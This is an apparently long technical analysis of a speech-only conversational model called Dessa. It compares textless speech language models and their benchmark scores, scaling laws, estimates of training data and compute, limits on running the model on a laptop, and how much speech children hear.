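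A company with Block's hardware could easily do this. SpidR's training took 16 × 24 = 384 processor-hours, which 72 comparable processors could complete in less than six hours if they shared the work evenly. Training the codec would add considerably to that. Mimi trained for 4 million steps, each using 128 clips of 12 seconds, or about 1.7 million hours of sound, counting repeats. A codec for a single purpose might need less.

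This approach would still not meet the strictest reading of Block's phrase, which excludes even the team's own encoder. To meet it, Block would have had to train all the parts together or have the sequence model predict the sound wave directly. The looser reading is more plausible because the page was written for the public.

### What the team's earlier papers reveal

The Dessa researchers had trained their own encoders before. Their model NWT generates video of the comedian John Oliver from recorded speech, and Mama and colleagues trained it on 33.4 hours of his television show. They first trained an encoder and decoder to compress each video frame into a grid of 16 by 14 units, which they called Memcodes. They then froze those weights and trained a separate model to predict the Memcodes from the sound. A textless model with a codec has the same basic design, except that its input and output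 are both speech.

Each Memcode combines several choices from a small codebook, so h choices from N entries give N^h possible values. In a test on handwritten digits, two choices from 46 entries gave 46² = 2,116 possible values. The choices are parallel, unlike Mimi's codebooks, which form a chain of corrections.

Mama and colleagues also judged whether a rebuilt image resembled the original without a pretrained model. They compared the two using networks that they trained alongside the codec, instead of VGGNet, the pretrained image-recognition network that developers often use. The same technique works for sound, and they named audio generation as a possible next application.

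NWT also involved a tradeoff between speed and quality. One version predicted a whole video frame at once and could run in real time. Another predicted one Memcode at a time, and viewers rated its video as more natural, at about 2.8 compared with 2.4 or 2.5 for the faster version and 4.8 for real video. A similar tradeoff arises in a live speech model that predicts several units per frame.

In 2022, three of the Dessa researchers worked with continuous values. Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam (2022), in *Efficient-VDVAE*, improved a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data into continuous numbers and to generate new examples from them. It does so by maximising

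E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is an image and z its compressed description. The expression E[log p(x | z)] is higher when the model can rebuild the image accurately from z. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the description q(z | x) departs from p(z), what the model would expect without seeing the image. The model therefore stores information only if it improves the copy enough to justify the penalty.

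With this balance, about 3 percent of the numbers in z held nearly all the useful information. Removing the other 97 percent reduced an encoded collection of face photographs from 4,433 to 133 gigabytes with little loss of accuracy. The uncompressed images take up only 50 gigabytes, so a sequence model would need a more compact description. The practical gains were in training, which became up to 2.6 times faster and needed up to 20 times less memory. Hazami and colleagues tested only images, but their interest in efficient, stable training fits Block's statement that it trained Dessa on a single cabinet of processors.

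The two papers make it plausible that this team could build every part of a speech model itself. They are less useful for identifying Dessa's design, because one uses discrete units and the other continuous values, and both are more than four years old. Block describes Dessa only as "Audio in, audio out" and has not said whether the model predicts semantic units, acoustic units, continuous values or the sound wave itself.

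## Learning words and grammar by predicting sound

A textless model learns from long sequences of units, with no spaces between words and no labels. It can still learn words and some grammar, because knowing them helps it predict the next unit. The utterance "dogs eat meat" shows how.

*Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an average spoken word takes up 12 to 25 units, so a recording of "dogs eat meat" might contain 36 to 75. For simplicity, this example gives each speech sound one unit, so the phrase has nine: d, o, g, z, ee, t, m, ee, t.

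After the sounds d and o, the next sound in English is often g, as in "dog", or one of a few others, as in "doll" and "dock". A model that has encountered "dog" thousands of times might give g a probability of 0.3, for a penalty of 1.2. After "dogs", thousands of words could come next, so ee might get a probability of only 0.02, for a penalty of 3.9. The next sound tends to be easier to predict within a word than between words. By learning which sequences recur, the model acquires something like a vocabulary without being given a list of words.

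Learning grammar requires information from further back. After "eat", the next sound could be an s, which would make "eats". English speakers say "the dog eats" but "dogs eat", so the z at the end of "dogs" makes that s less likely. In the simplified sequence, the z is three units back. In a real recording it would be a dozen or more units back, and in "dogs that live on farms eat meat" it would be at least 60.

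Some knowledge of meaning also helps predict the next sound. "Meat" and "music" begin with the same sound, but people talk about dogs eating meat far more often than about dogs eating music. A model that predicts "ee" after "dogs eat m" has learned which words tend to occur together. This is a limited kind of meaning, because the model has no experience of dogs or meat.

### Testing words, grammar and stories

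A base model can't reliably answer questions about grammar, so researchers play it two recordings and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The usual score for a recording of T units is the average

(1/T) ∑ log p(u_t | u_1, …, u_(t−1)), with t running from 1 to T

Averaging keeps the longer recording from scoring lower just because it has more units. The model is correct if it gives the higher score to the real word, grammatical sentence or sensible ending. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time on all the tests below.

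sWUGGY tests words. One pair consists of "brick" and "blick", which sounds like an English word but isn't one. sBLIMP tests grammar with pairs such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat".

Spoken StoryCloze tests whether a model can follow a story. Each item has four opening sentences and two possible endings. For example, a girl might train for months and win a race, and in the right ending she might hang the medal on her wall. In the easier version, Topic StoryCloze, the wrong ending comes from another story and might be about burnt soup. In the harder version, the wrong ending fits the topic but not the events, so the girl might be ashamed of losing. Hassid and colleagues, who created both spoken versions, found that people chose correctly 90.2 percent of the time on the easier version and 79.9 percent on the harder one.

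A model that scores just above 50 percent has learned little. If it answers some pairs reliably and picks at random on the rest, a score of 60 percent means it answers only one pair in five reliably.

*Flow-SLM* reports that adding more varied speech to a model's training data raised its grammar score slightly but lowered its word score. The paper suggests this may be because half of sWUGGY's vocabulary comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. A model trained on conversation, like Dessa, could be at a similar disadvantage.

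### Early textless models

In 2021, GSLM set the pattern for later work. Lakhotia and colleagues trained its encoder, sequence model and decoder separately, and compared three encoders with inventories of 50, 100 and 200 units. The best inventory size depended on the encoder and the task. GSLM learned a good deal about words but scored only 54.2 percent on grammar.

*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) combined semantic units, which helped the model stay coherent, with acoustic units from a codec, which preserved the sound. Given a few seconds of speech from an unfamiliar person, the model continued in the same voice with plausible sentences. The method also produced coherent continuations of piano music, so nothing in it is specific to language. AudioLM's grammar score of 64.7 percent remained unusually high for years.

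Hassid and colleagues built TWIST in 2023, initialising it from a text model. Its largest version had 13 billion weights and learned from about 150,000 hours of recordings, but it scored lower on grammar than the much smaller AudioLM.

These models produced short continuations, and textless speech tended to lose coherence after tens of seconds. *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (2024) introduced SpeechSSM, which can generate up to 16 minutes of speech in one session. Most sequence models use every earlier unit to predict the next one, which takes a lot of computation in a long recording. SpeechSSM instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier units. It produces a monologue, so it does not have to respond to another speaker.

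### The best results so far

Meta's November 2026 results, released a month after Block presented Dessa, are the strongest published for speech-only training. They appear in *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026), which also compiles scores for earlier models.

| Model | Weights | Hours of speech | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Harder StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 100 million | 6,000 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
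| AudioLM | 300 million | 60,000 | 71.5 | 64.7 | – | – |
| TWIST (text-initialised) | 13 billion | 150,000 | 74.5 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 55.4 |
| Moshi, speech-only version | 7 billion | 7 million | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| GSLM2, audiobooks | 1.2 billion | 60,000 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 57.6 |
| GSLM2, conversational speech | 6.5 billion | 6 million | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |

The smaller GSLM2 model in the table beat the speech-only version of Moshi on every test, with about a sixth as many weights and less than a hundredth as much training speech. The larger one matched people on the easier story test but scored far below them on the harder one.

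Most earlier models take their semantic units from one encoder layer. GSLM2 takes them from six, so each position in the sequence has six units. When layers were tested individually, the earlier layers were better for words and grammar, and the later layers were better for following a story. To check that the gain came from using different layers, Higuchi and colleagues gave a model six copies of the units from one layer. It did no better than a model with a single copy.

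GSLM2's grammar score probably overstates how much grammar it learned. After training on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, it scored 71.8 percent on sBLIMP, slightly above a text model trained on transcripts of the same audiobooks. But Higuchi and colleagues found that the synthesiser used for the test recordings had spelled out some words, including "WHO", letter by letter in the ungrammatical sentences. This made those sentences sound odd for reasons unrelated to grammar.

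They also used a newer test, LongTail-Swap, that is less affected by these flaws. In one part, a model has to choose between "He couldn't sleep last night" and "He couldn't sleeping last night". GSLM2 scored 78.5 percent on such word endings, while the text model scored 94.2 percent. On agreement between words, as in "dogs eat", the scores were 69.9 and 85.4 percent. The gap remained even for common words, so rare vocabulary doesn't explain it.

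The results also vary by language. With 6,000 hours of French parliamentary speech, GSLM2 scored 69.4 percent on a French grammar test, compared with 95.0 for a text model trained on transcripts. The researchers had already removed pairs that sound the same, such as "aurais" and "aurait".

Choosing between two recordings is easier than producing speech, so Higuchi and colleagues also had the audiobook models continue recordings. Another language model rated transcripts of these continuations from 1 to 5. Under ordinary settings, GSLM2 averaged 3.60, the matching text model 3.27, and the real continuations about 4.5. Which model scored higher depended on the amount of data and the settings, but both scored well below the real speech.

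GSLM2 is an imperfect guide to Dessa, even though it learned from conversational recordings. Those recordings were cut into clips of at most 90 seconds, so it had little chance to learn how a long conversation develops. Its units are also not explicitly designed to preserve intonation and other features of the voice. Dessa needs these features to respond to emotion and sound natural, but a model that also has to predict them may learn language more slowly.

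### What a text-trained start is worth

TWIST starts training its speech model from the weights of a text language model, which Block's rule against pretrained models excludes. Hassid and colleagues measured how much this helps by training pairs of models on the same speech, one starting from a text language model and the other from random weights.

The text-initialised models did at least as well with 10 percent of the speech as the others did with all of it. In one pair with about 350 million weights, the text-initialised model also reached the same quality of prediction in about a quarter of the training steps. Starting from a model trained on images was worse than starting from scratch, so earlier training alone doesn't explain the advantage.

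The advantage looks much smaller in the final test scores. Higuchi and colleagues' compilation includes a similar comparison for Moshi with far more speech.

| Model | Starting weights | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Harder StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights, 150,000 hours | Random | 72.2 | 56.5 | – | – |
| 1.3 billion weights, 150,000 hours | Text model | 72.7 | 57.0 | 70.6 | 52.4 |
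| Moshi, 7 million hours | Random | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| Moshi, 7 million hours | Text model | 74.3 | 58.9 | 81.8 | 58.7 |

With 7 million hours of speech, starting Moshi from a text-trained model instead of from scratch slightly lowered its scores on words and grammar and raised its scores on stories by 1 to 2 points. A developer with that much speech would lose little on these tests by starting from scratch, but one with a tenth or a hundredth as much would probably lose more. How much Block lost by avoiding text and pretrained models therefore depends on how many recordings it had.

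The tests may also miss differences that listeners notice. When people rated spoken continuations, they preferred those of the text-initialised model. The model trained from scratch stayed on topic when asked to continue "Can we please go swimming at the beach", but it made grammatical mistakes. Even so, Hassid and colleagues saw no major transfer of knowledge about meaning from the text model, though continued training on speech units preserved some useful prediction patterns.

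Systems that keep using text gain far more. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 99.6 percent on the harder story test in Higuchi and colleagues' comparison, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 99.4. The researchers asked these systems directly which recording was better, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with GSLM2's 63.2. But the difference in method alone can't explain a gap of 36 points. Block therefore lost much more by avoiding text than a convenient set of starting weights.

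### How language skill grows with computing

A speech-only model might catch up if its developers made it large enough. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, investigated this by training more than 50 models, with between 20 million and 823 million weights, on up to 160,000 hours of speech. They fitted a formula that researchers had developed for text models:

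L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average penalty per unit on new recordings, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training units. E is the penalty that would remain even for a perfect model, because no model can predict speech exactly. The second term is the penalty added by the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty added by limited data.

For speech, the fit gave E = 1.73, A = 13.9, B = 39.8, α = 0.25 and β = 0.24. With 823 million weights and 10.9 billion units, the formula gives

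1.73 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.97

Limited data therefore added about twice as much to this model's loss as limited size did. The exponents determine how quickly these terms shrink as data and size grow. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as much speech. For text, where earlier researchers found β = 0.35, it takes about 7 times as much data.

Cuervo and Marxer then related computing to test scores. Over the range they studied, a score Q grew roughly as

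Q ∝ C^γ

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The ratio of the two exponents shows how much extra computing a speech model needs to make the same proportional improvement as a text model.

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Increase in computing for speech to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLIMP) | 0.066 | 0.021 | About 1,400 times |
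| Topic StoryCloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | About 36 times |
| Harder StoryCloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | About 500 times |

The grammar result is the source of the study's best-known finding, that language skill grows up to three orders of magnitude (1,000 times) more slowly in speech models than in text models. How much more computing a speech model needs depends on the size of the improvement, so the gap is not always a thousandfold. A speech model needs about 9 times its original computing to match the grammar gain a text model gets from doubling its own, and nearly 2 million times to match the gain from a hundredfold increase.

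Such large extrapolations are unreliable. Cuervo and Marxer consider their estimates optimistic, partly because scores level off as they approach their maximum. They also compared their models with Pythia, a family of text models that had probably trained for longer than was efficient, which made text look worse than it should. The estimates could also be too pessimistic. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every scale. Larger models usually need different settings, so better-tuned speech models might have improved faster.

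### Why speech-only models lag

The most obvious explanation is the length of audio sequences. Ramapuram and colleagues' speech model has to process 80 frames for each second of conversation, about 20 times as many items as a text model. Cuervo and Marxer's models could take in 2,050 units at a time, at 25 units per second, so they could use only the last 82 seconds, whereas the reason for an event in an audiobook may have come several chapters earlier.

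To test whether this mattered, Cuervo and Marxer synthesised 72,000 hours of speech from very short stories, each of which fitted within the limit. Models trained on these stories did better on both StoryCloze tests than models trained on an equal amount of audiobooks. The improvement remained when the test used different voices. Block could not have done this without breaking its rule, because the stories began as text.

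Shortening the sequences, which should also help, has had mixed results. When Cuervo and Marxer merged common runs of units into single items, cutting the length by about 40 percent, grammar and story scores improved more slowly as compute increased. *ZeroSyl* (2026) had more success with units about as long as a syllable. Its model scored 60.5 percent on grammar after 6,000 hours of speech, compared with 56.4 and 59.1 for earlier syllable-based designs. GSLM2 reached 67.2 with the same amount of speech, although its sequences are about twice as long as those of a similar model with one unit per position. Long sequences are a burden, but shortening them does not help if it removes distinctions that the model needs.

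Variable pronunciation is a second difficulty. If an encoder turns two recordings of "dogs" into different units, the model has to learn separately that each predicts "eat" rather than "eats". More consistent units should reduce this duplication, and results from SpidR 2.0, the encoder in GSLM2, support this. Its units last 70 to 90 milliseconds on average, close to the length of a speech sound, compared with about 40 for its predecessor, SpidR. Higuchi and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, using units from a single layer of each encoder. The SpidR 2.0 units raised the grammar score from 62.4 to 69.6 percent.

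A model may also use much of its capacity on voices and background noise. Higuchi and colleagues compared 6,000 hours each of audiobooks and European Parliament recordings, which vary more in speaker, microphone and noise. With audiobooks, GSLM2 was 3.2 points behind a text model on words and 0.4 points ahead on grammar. With the parliamentary recordings, it was 11.4 points behind on words and 6.7 behind on grammar. The two collections also differ in vocabulary and style, but the text models learned from transcripts of the same speech, so those differences should affect both kinds of model. Noise therefore probably caused much of the wider gap.

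Adding acoustic units gives a model still more to predict. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) describes Llama-Mimi, a model that places semantic and acoustic units in one long sequence. It has 8 billion weights and started from a text model, but it scored 55.1 percent on grammar, only about a point more than GSLM with 100 million weights. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the acoustic units, but the result suggests that reproducing a voice in detail can make a model worse at language. The paper concludes that speech-only models remain limited on language tasks, and gives this as a reason to train with text.

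The content of the recordings matters too. Ramapuram and colleagues note that speech has no equivalent of Wikipedia, a large collection of carefully edited, densely informative material. Better encoders can't add information that nobody mentioned in the recordings.

### Whether better units close the gap

If poor units cause much of the lag, Cuervo and Marxer's exponents describe one generation of encoders rather than speech itself. Higuchi and colleagues tested this with models trained on between 600 and 6 million hours of conversational speech, making the models larger as the data grew. They fitted the average error on sWUGGY, sBLIMP and Topic StoryCloze to

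error = a × H^(−γ)

where H is the number of hours and a larger γ means faster improvement. For comparison, they trained text models on automatic transcripts of the same recordings.

| Model | γ | Share of errors removed by ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| SpidR units | 0.040 | 9% |
| SpidR 2.0 units, one layer | 0.055 | 12% |
| GSLM2, six layers | 0.060 | 13% |
| Text | 0.073 | 15% |

Better units accounted for most of the improvement in the slope, γ, while using six layers mainly lowered the error by a similar proportion at every scale. At 6 million hours, a model with the older units would have needed roughly 10,000 times more data to match the text model, and GSLM2 would have needed about 100 times more.

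A hundredfold disadvantage is still large, and it would grow with scale because the text model improves faster. At these rates, GSLM2 needs about 16 times more speech to improve as much as a text model does with 10 times more text. GSLM2's improvement also varied by skill, with errors falling fastest on Topic StoryCloze (γ = 0.116) and slowest on words (γ = 0.044). Training on more conversation would therefore improve a model's ability to stay on topic faster than its vocabulary.

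Other recent studies disagree about how to divide additional computing between data and model size. Cuervo and Marxer found that the two should grow at about the same rate. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) found that data should grow faster, from about 13 training items per weight at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 58 at 10²³. That project also used text, so its ratios may not apply to a textless model.

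*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) combined runs of speech units into longer patches, which helped more as the models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the model chose the sensible continuation of a spoken passage 39.0 percent of the time, compared with 35.3 percent without patches. But its training data had twice as much text as speech, so the text may have helped it use the patches.

Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple tried to avoid units altogether by generating continuous values with diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into speech. They trained their models on conversational recordings without transcripts, and measured language by comparing how often short sequences of speech sounds occurred in generated and real speech. The match improved predictably with more computing, much as test scores had for models that predict units, so using continuous values did not remove the need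 for enormous scale.

Ramapuram and colleagues then trained a model with 16 billion weights on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced expressive speech with several speakers and languages, but it could not stay coherent over long passages, even though Whisper, a speech recogniser trained with transcripts, supplied it with a description of the preceding audio. They concluded that scaling speech-only models further is impractical without a new way of representing or modelling speech. They also know of no evidence that later tuning can give a model basic coherence if its main training did not. GSLM2, which appeared seven months later, offers a better representation, but its researchers tested only short continuations, so it does not overturn the conclusion about long passages.

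The Apple study also found that automatic ratings of sound quality came close to those for real recordings after relatively little training, while the measure of language was still improving at the largest scale. Such ratings match human opinion only loosely. Still, a model can sound convincingly human long before it has a good command of language, so the quality of Dessa's voice in Block's recordings is little evidence of how well it would manage a long conversation.

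## How much speech and computing Dessa may have needed

How much language Dessa could have learned depends on how much speech Block had and how much computing it used for training. Block has not disclosed either amount. Its statements about words, hardware and laptops allow rough estimates, some of which span a factor of ten.

### Words and hours

Converting Block's "hundreds of times fewer words" to hours of speech requires assumptions about how much text a language model learns from, how many words that text contains, what number "hundreds" stands for and how fast people talk.

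Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is 0.75 words per token. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent text model, reports 12.5 trillion tokens of training data, or more than 15 trillion when the text is divided as other models divide it. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion. "Hundreds of times" could mean 200 to 900 times. People talking at 150 words a minute produce 9,000 words an hour.

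| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Text model's training data | 15 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens |
| Words, at 0.75 per token | 11.25 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Divided by | 900 | 200 |
| Words in Dessa's training speech | 12.5 billion | 135 billion |
| Hours, at 9,000 words per hour | 1.4 million | 15 million |

Dessa's training speech would then amount to between 160 and 1,700 years of non-stop conversation.

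The number of words per token has little effect on the estimates. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026), a study of language-model design, assumes 0.24 tokens per byte of ordinary prose. At six bytes per word, including the space, that gives 0.69 words per token and lowers both estimates by about 7 percent.

The speaking rate matters more because it depends on how much silence the recordings contain. For *BabySLM*, Lavechin, Sy and colleagues (2023) used recordings of American parents and children, keeping only the stretches in which someone was speaking. These contained 1.2 million words in 128 hours, or about 9,400 an hour. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) collected home recordings from eight families. These have more pauses and contain roughly 3,000 to 4,000 words an hour. If Block's recordings have as many pauses as these home recordings, the same number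 of words would take more than twice as many hours as in *BabySLM*.

The largest uncertainty is which text model Block had in mind. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, for which the same calculation gives only 28,000 to 125,000 hours. Block probably means current models, since it writes that language models need "an insane amount of text". Block may also be counting words again each time training repeats a recording. If so, four passes would reduce the low estimate to about 350,000 hours of different recordings.

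Other speech models were trained on similar amounts. Meta's larger GSLM2 model was trained on 6 million hours of conversational speech, Moshi on 7 million hours, and Apple's largest speech-only model on tens of millions. At 9,000 words an hour, GSLM2's recordings contain about 54 billion words, which is 200 to 500 times fewer than current text models receive. Block's statement would therefore be equally true of GSLM2, so it isn't evidence that Dessa learned unusually efficiently.

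A developer who starts from an existing model needs far less speech. Josh Talks built *Human-1*, a full-duplex model for Hindi, by training Moshi on 26,000 hours of conversations from 14,695 speakers. Those hours are less than 2 percent of the low estimate for Dessa.

### Bytes per word

At 9,000 words an hour, each word lasts 0.4 seconds on average, so a spoken word still takes up about 3,200 times as many bytes as a written one. Recording each speaker on a separate track doubles that ratio, because the listener's silence is then stored too.

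Compression removes most of this difference. At Mimi's 1,100 bits per second, a spoken word takes 55 bytes, about nine times as many as the written word. Semantic units at 450 bits per second reduce that to about 23 bytes, or four times as many as the written word.

At the high estimate of 15 million hours, the uncompressed audio would take up about 2.6 million gigabytes. Encoded as Mimi's units, it would take up about 7,400 gigabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives. The difficulty of learning from speech therefore comes more from its variability and long sequences than from its size in bytes.

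### Computing on one cabinet

Based on NVIDIA's specifications, each of the 72 processors in Block's cabinet can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This figure is for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, and for dense calculations, which don't skip zeros to save time. The whole cabinet could perform up to 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Training never reaches this maximum, because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assuming that Block achieved 40 percent of it, one month of training would involve

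1.8 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations

For comparison, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each item it learns from. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its total was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

A month on Block's cabinet would provide about 60 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. The actual training time is unknown. A week would provide about 14 percent of GPT-3's total, and six months about 3.6 times that total. Using 8-bit numbers, which these processors handle twice as fast, could nearly double each figure.

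Cuervo and Marxer found that speech models improve much more slowly than text models as computing grows, so the same amount of computing would not give Dessa GPT-3's command of language. The comparison with GPT-3 still helps in judging whether one cabinet could have processed millions of hours of speech.

If Dessa has 7 billion weights, as Moshi does, and takes 12.5 steps per second of sound, one pass through 15 million hours would involve 675 billion steps and take about five days. If each of eight units per frame needed its own step, training would take about five weeks. With 1.4 million hours, it would take ten hours with one step per frame and three and a half days with eight.

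These times are minimums because they leave out the encoder, repeated passes, failed experiments and the extra work of relating each moment to a long conversation. Even so, one cabinet could plausibly handle any amount of speech in the estimated range, so knowing Block's hardware doesn't narrow the range. Using a single cabinet is also less remarkable than it may sound, because one cabinet can now do computing that would have required a large data centre a few years ago.

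### How large a model could run on a laptop

Block's statement that Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip says more about the model's size. Each time a model generates an item, the chip has to read nearly all of its weights from memory. Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, sets a ceiling:

weights × bytes per weight × steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth

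Apple lists a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second for the faster version of the M4 Max and 410 for the slower one. A developer can also shrink a model by storing each weight with less precision, in one byte or half a byte instead of two, though this may make its predictions worse. With the faster version, the estimated ceilings are:

| Steps per second | Two bytes per weight | One byte | Half a byte |
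|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 billion weights | 68 billion | 137 billion |
| 12.5 | 22 billion | 44 billion | 87 billion |
| 100 | 2.7 billion | 5.5 billion | 11 billion |

The first rate comes from Standard Intelligence's *hertz-dev*, an open conversational model that takes in both speakers' audio and produces one side of the conversation. Moshi's large network runs at the second rate. The third would apply to a simple design that puts all the units in one long sequence and takes a full model step for each of the eight units in every frame.

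Dessa is probably well below these ceilings. Software rarely uses all the available bandwidth, and during a long conversation the chip must also read the model's stored record of what came before. Block says Dessa runs faster than real time, which requires some spare capacity. On the slower M4 Max, the ceilings are a quarter lower, and the whole model must fit in memory, which can be as little as 36 gigabytes.

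Block's choice of the M4 Max as the minimum might also suggest a lower limit on Dessa's size. Apple's next chip down, the M4 Pro, reads memory at 273 gigabytes per second. If that was too slow for Dessa, then at 12.5 steps per second and two bytes per weight, the model would have more than about 11 billion weights. This is weak evidence, because Block may not have tested a cheaper machine, or Dessa may need more arithmetic than the M4 Pro can handle.

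Some designs avoid the ceiling. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups at each step. If a model used 6 billion of its 60 billion weights at a time, the ceiling would apply to the 6 billion, although all 60 billion would have to fit in memory. A model can also take fewer steps per second by predicting several frames in each step. This helps less in live conversation, because a model that generates too far ahead can't respond to what the other person says in the meantime.

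The ceiling on Dessa's size matters because larger models tend to store more facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a significant gap on tests of knowledge between the larger and smaller versions of a text model, and attributes it to the number of weights. If Dessa fits on a laptop, it has less room for facts than the largest text models, however many hours of speech it was trained on.

### How many words children hear

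Block's comparison of Dessa with babies is fair in that both learn without text, but less fair on the amount of speech, since even the low estimate for Dessa is far more than any child hears.

In a study of 329 American families, recorders worn by young children more than four months old picked up an average of about 12,600 adult words in a 12-hour day. Software counted the words, including those spoken to other people. Families differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 4,300 words. At the average rate, a child would hear about 4.6 million words a year and 23 million by the age of five.

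This average is about 1,050 words an hour, counting quiet hours. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* lists averages from 972 to 2,729 across earlier studies, so totals are much higher with some methods and in some families.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, uses a wider range, 100,000 to 1 million words a month, to cover children who hear unusually few or unusually many. That adds up to 6 million to 60 million words by the age of five.

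| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child of five, low estimate | 6 million |
| Child of five, high estimate | 60 million |
| Adult of 20 who reads a lot | 400 million |
| Dessa | 12.5 billion to 135 billion (estimate) |
| Current text model | 11 trillion to 27 trillion (estimate) |

Even the low estimate for Dessa is about 200 times what a five-year-old hears in a very talkative home. A person hearing a million words a month would need more than a thousand years to hear that many. If Block had GPT-3 in mind instead, Dessa's total could be as low as 250 million words, which is within the range of what an adult has heard. So low a total is unlikely for a model that holds realistic conversations, since published textless models have needed far more speech to reach even modest scores on language tests.

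The learners also gain different abilities from these amounts of speech. Block's recordings are of adult conversation, with a wider vocabulary and more subjects than a toddler can discuss. But children can hold simple conversations at age three, when those who hear the most speech have heard about 3,000 hours of it, according to Lavechin and colleagues. No published model comes close to holding simple conversations after learning from 3,000 hours of ordinary recordings.

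### What models learn from a child's share of speech

Researchers have tested how much a model can learn from about as much audio as a child hears. One such model, STELA, has the same basic design as GSLM. Its encoder learns to distinguish the sound that actually came next from sounds taken from other moments. *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* introduced STELA to test whether a learner needs to know about phonemes or words before it can start to recognise them.

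Räsänen (2026) reviews the results in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*. The researchers trained versions of STELA on between 50 and 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks; 3,200 hours is about as much speech as a three-year-old might have heard. STELA separated similar speech sounds correctly 75 percent of the time after 50 hours of training and more than 81 percent of the time after 3,200 hours. Like infants, it did this better in the language it had learned from than in the other one.

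Words were harder. After 3,200 hours of speech, STELA rated the real word above the invented one in almost 63 percent of pairs, the score it would get by identifying the real word in about a quarter of them and guessing the rest. It did better on words that were common in the audiobooks, another similarity to children, but its score rose only slowly with more speech.

Audiobooks are much clearer than the speech around a child. For BabySLM, Lavechin and colleagues created tests from words and simple sentences that children hear, such as "hello" against "lello" and "the good mom" against "the mom good". They trained STELA on recordings from microphones that children wore during everyday life, and on recordings of children playing and talking with their parents. They also trained text-based models on transcripts of the parent-child recordings to separate the difficulty of sound from the difficulty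 of language.

| Training material | Hours | Words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-worn recordings, as sound | 1,024 | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| Parents and children, as sound | 128 | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Parents and children, as phonemes | 128 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| Parents and children, as written words | 128 | – | 65.1% |

Guessing would score about 50 percent, so STELA learned no measurable vocabulary or grammar from the child-worn recordings. The model given phonemes began to recognise words after 16 hours, or about 150,000 words, and improved by about the same amount with each further doubling of the data. The conversations therefore contained enough information to learn some words, but STELA could not extract much of it from the sound.

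With 1,024 hours of audiobooks, the same design did clearly better on words but reached only 52.8 percent on grammar. Lavechin and colleagues suggest that STELA's units changed too much with distance, background noise and mumbling. The test recordings were also clear synthetic speech, unlike the home recordings. Lavechin and colleagues still count this as a real failure, because infants move easily from a noisy home to a quiet laboratory.

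*Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data* (2024) found a similar problem with speech sounds. A model trained on audiobooks became better at the sounds of its own language than at foreign ones, but a model trained on child-worn recordings did not. According to Räsänen, the researchers recovered part of the advantage by helping the model separate speech from other noise and one speaker from another, and by artificially varying the recordings. Block may have gotten some of this help unintentionally, because the voices are already separated when each speaker is recorded on a separate track.

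The most successful child-scale experiment so far avoids the noise. Raviv and colleagues recorded eight children at home for up to 990 days. They collected 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech near each child, containing roughly 6 million to 27 million words. They trained a separate model on each child's speech, day by day in the original order. At the end of each day, the model also replayed passages from earlier days, much as the brain is thought to revisit memories during sleep.

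For one child, whom the researchers call Coral, the model developed units for 38 of 39 English phonemes. After 24 months of her speech, it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist of early vocabulary, and thousands of words overall. With 30 percent of the speech, it learned 80 of the checklist words, and with 10 percent it learned none. Across the eight children, the models reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the children, on average.

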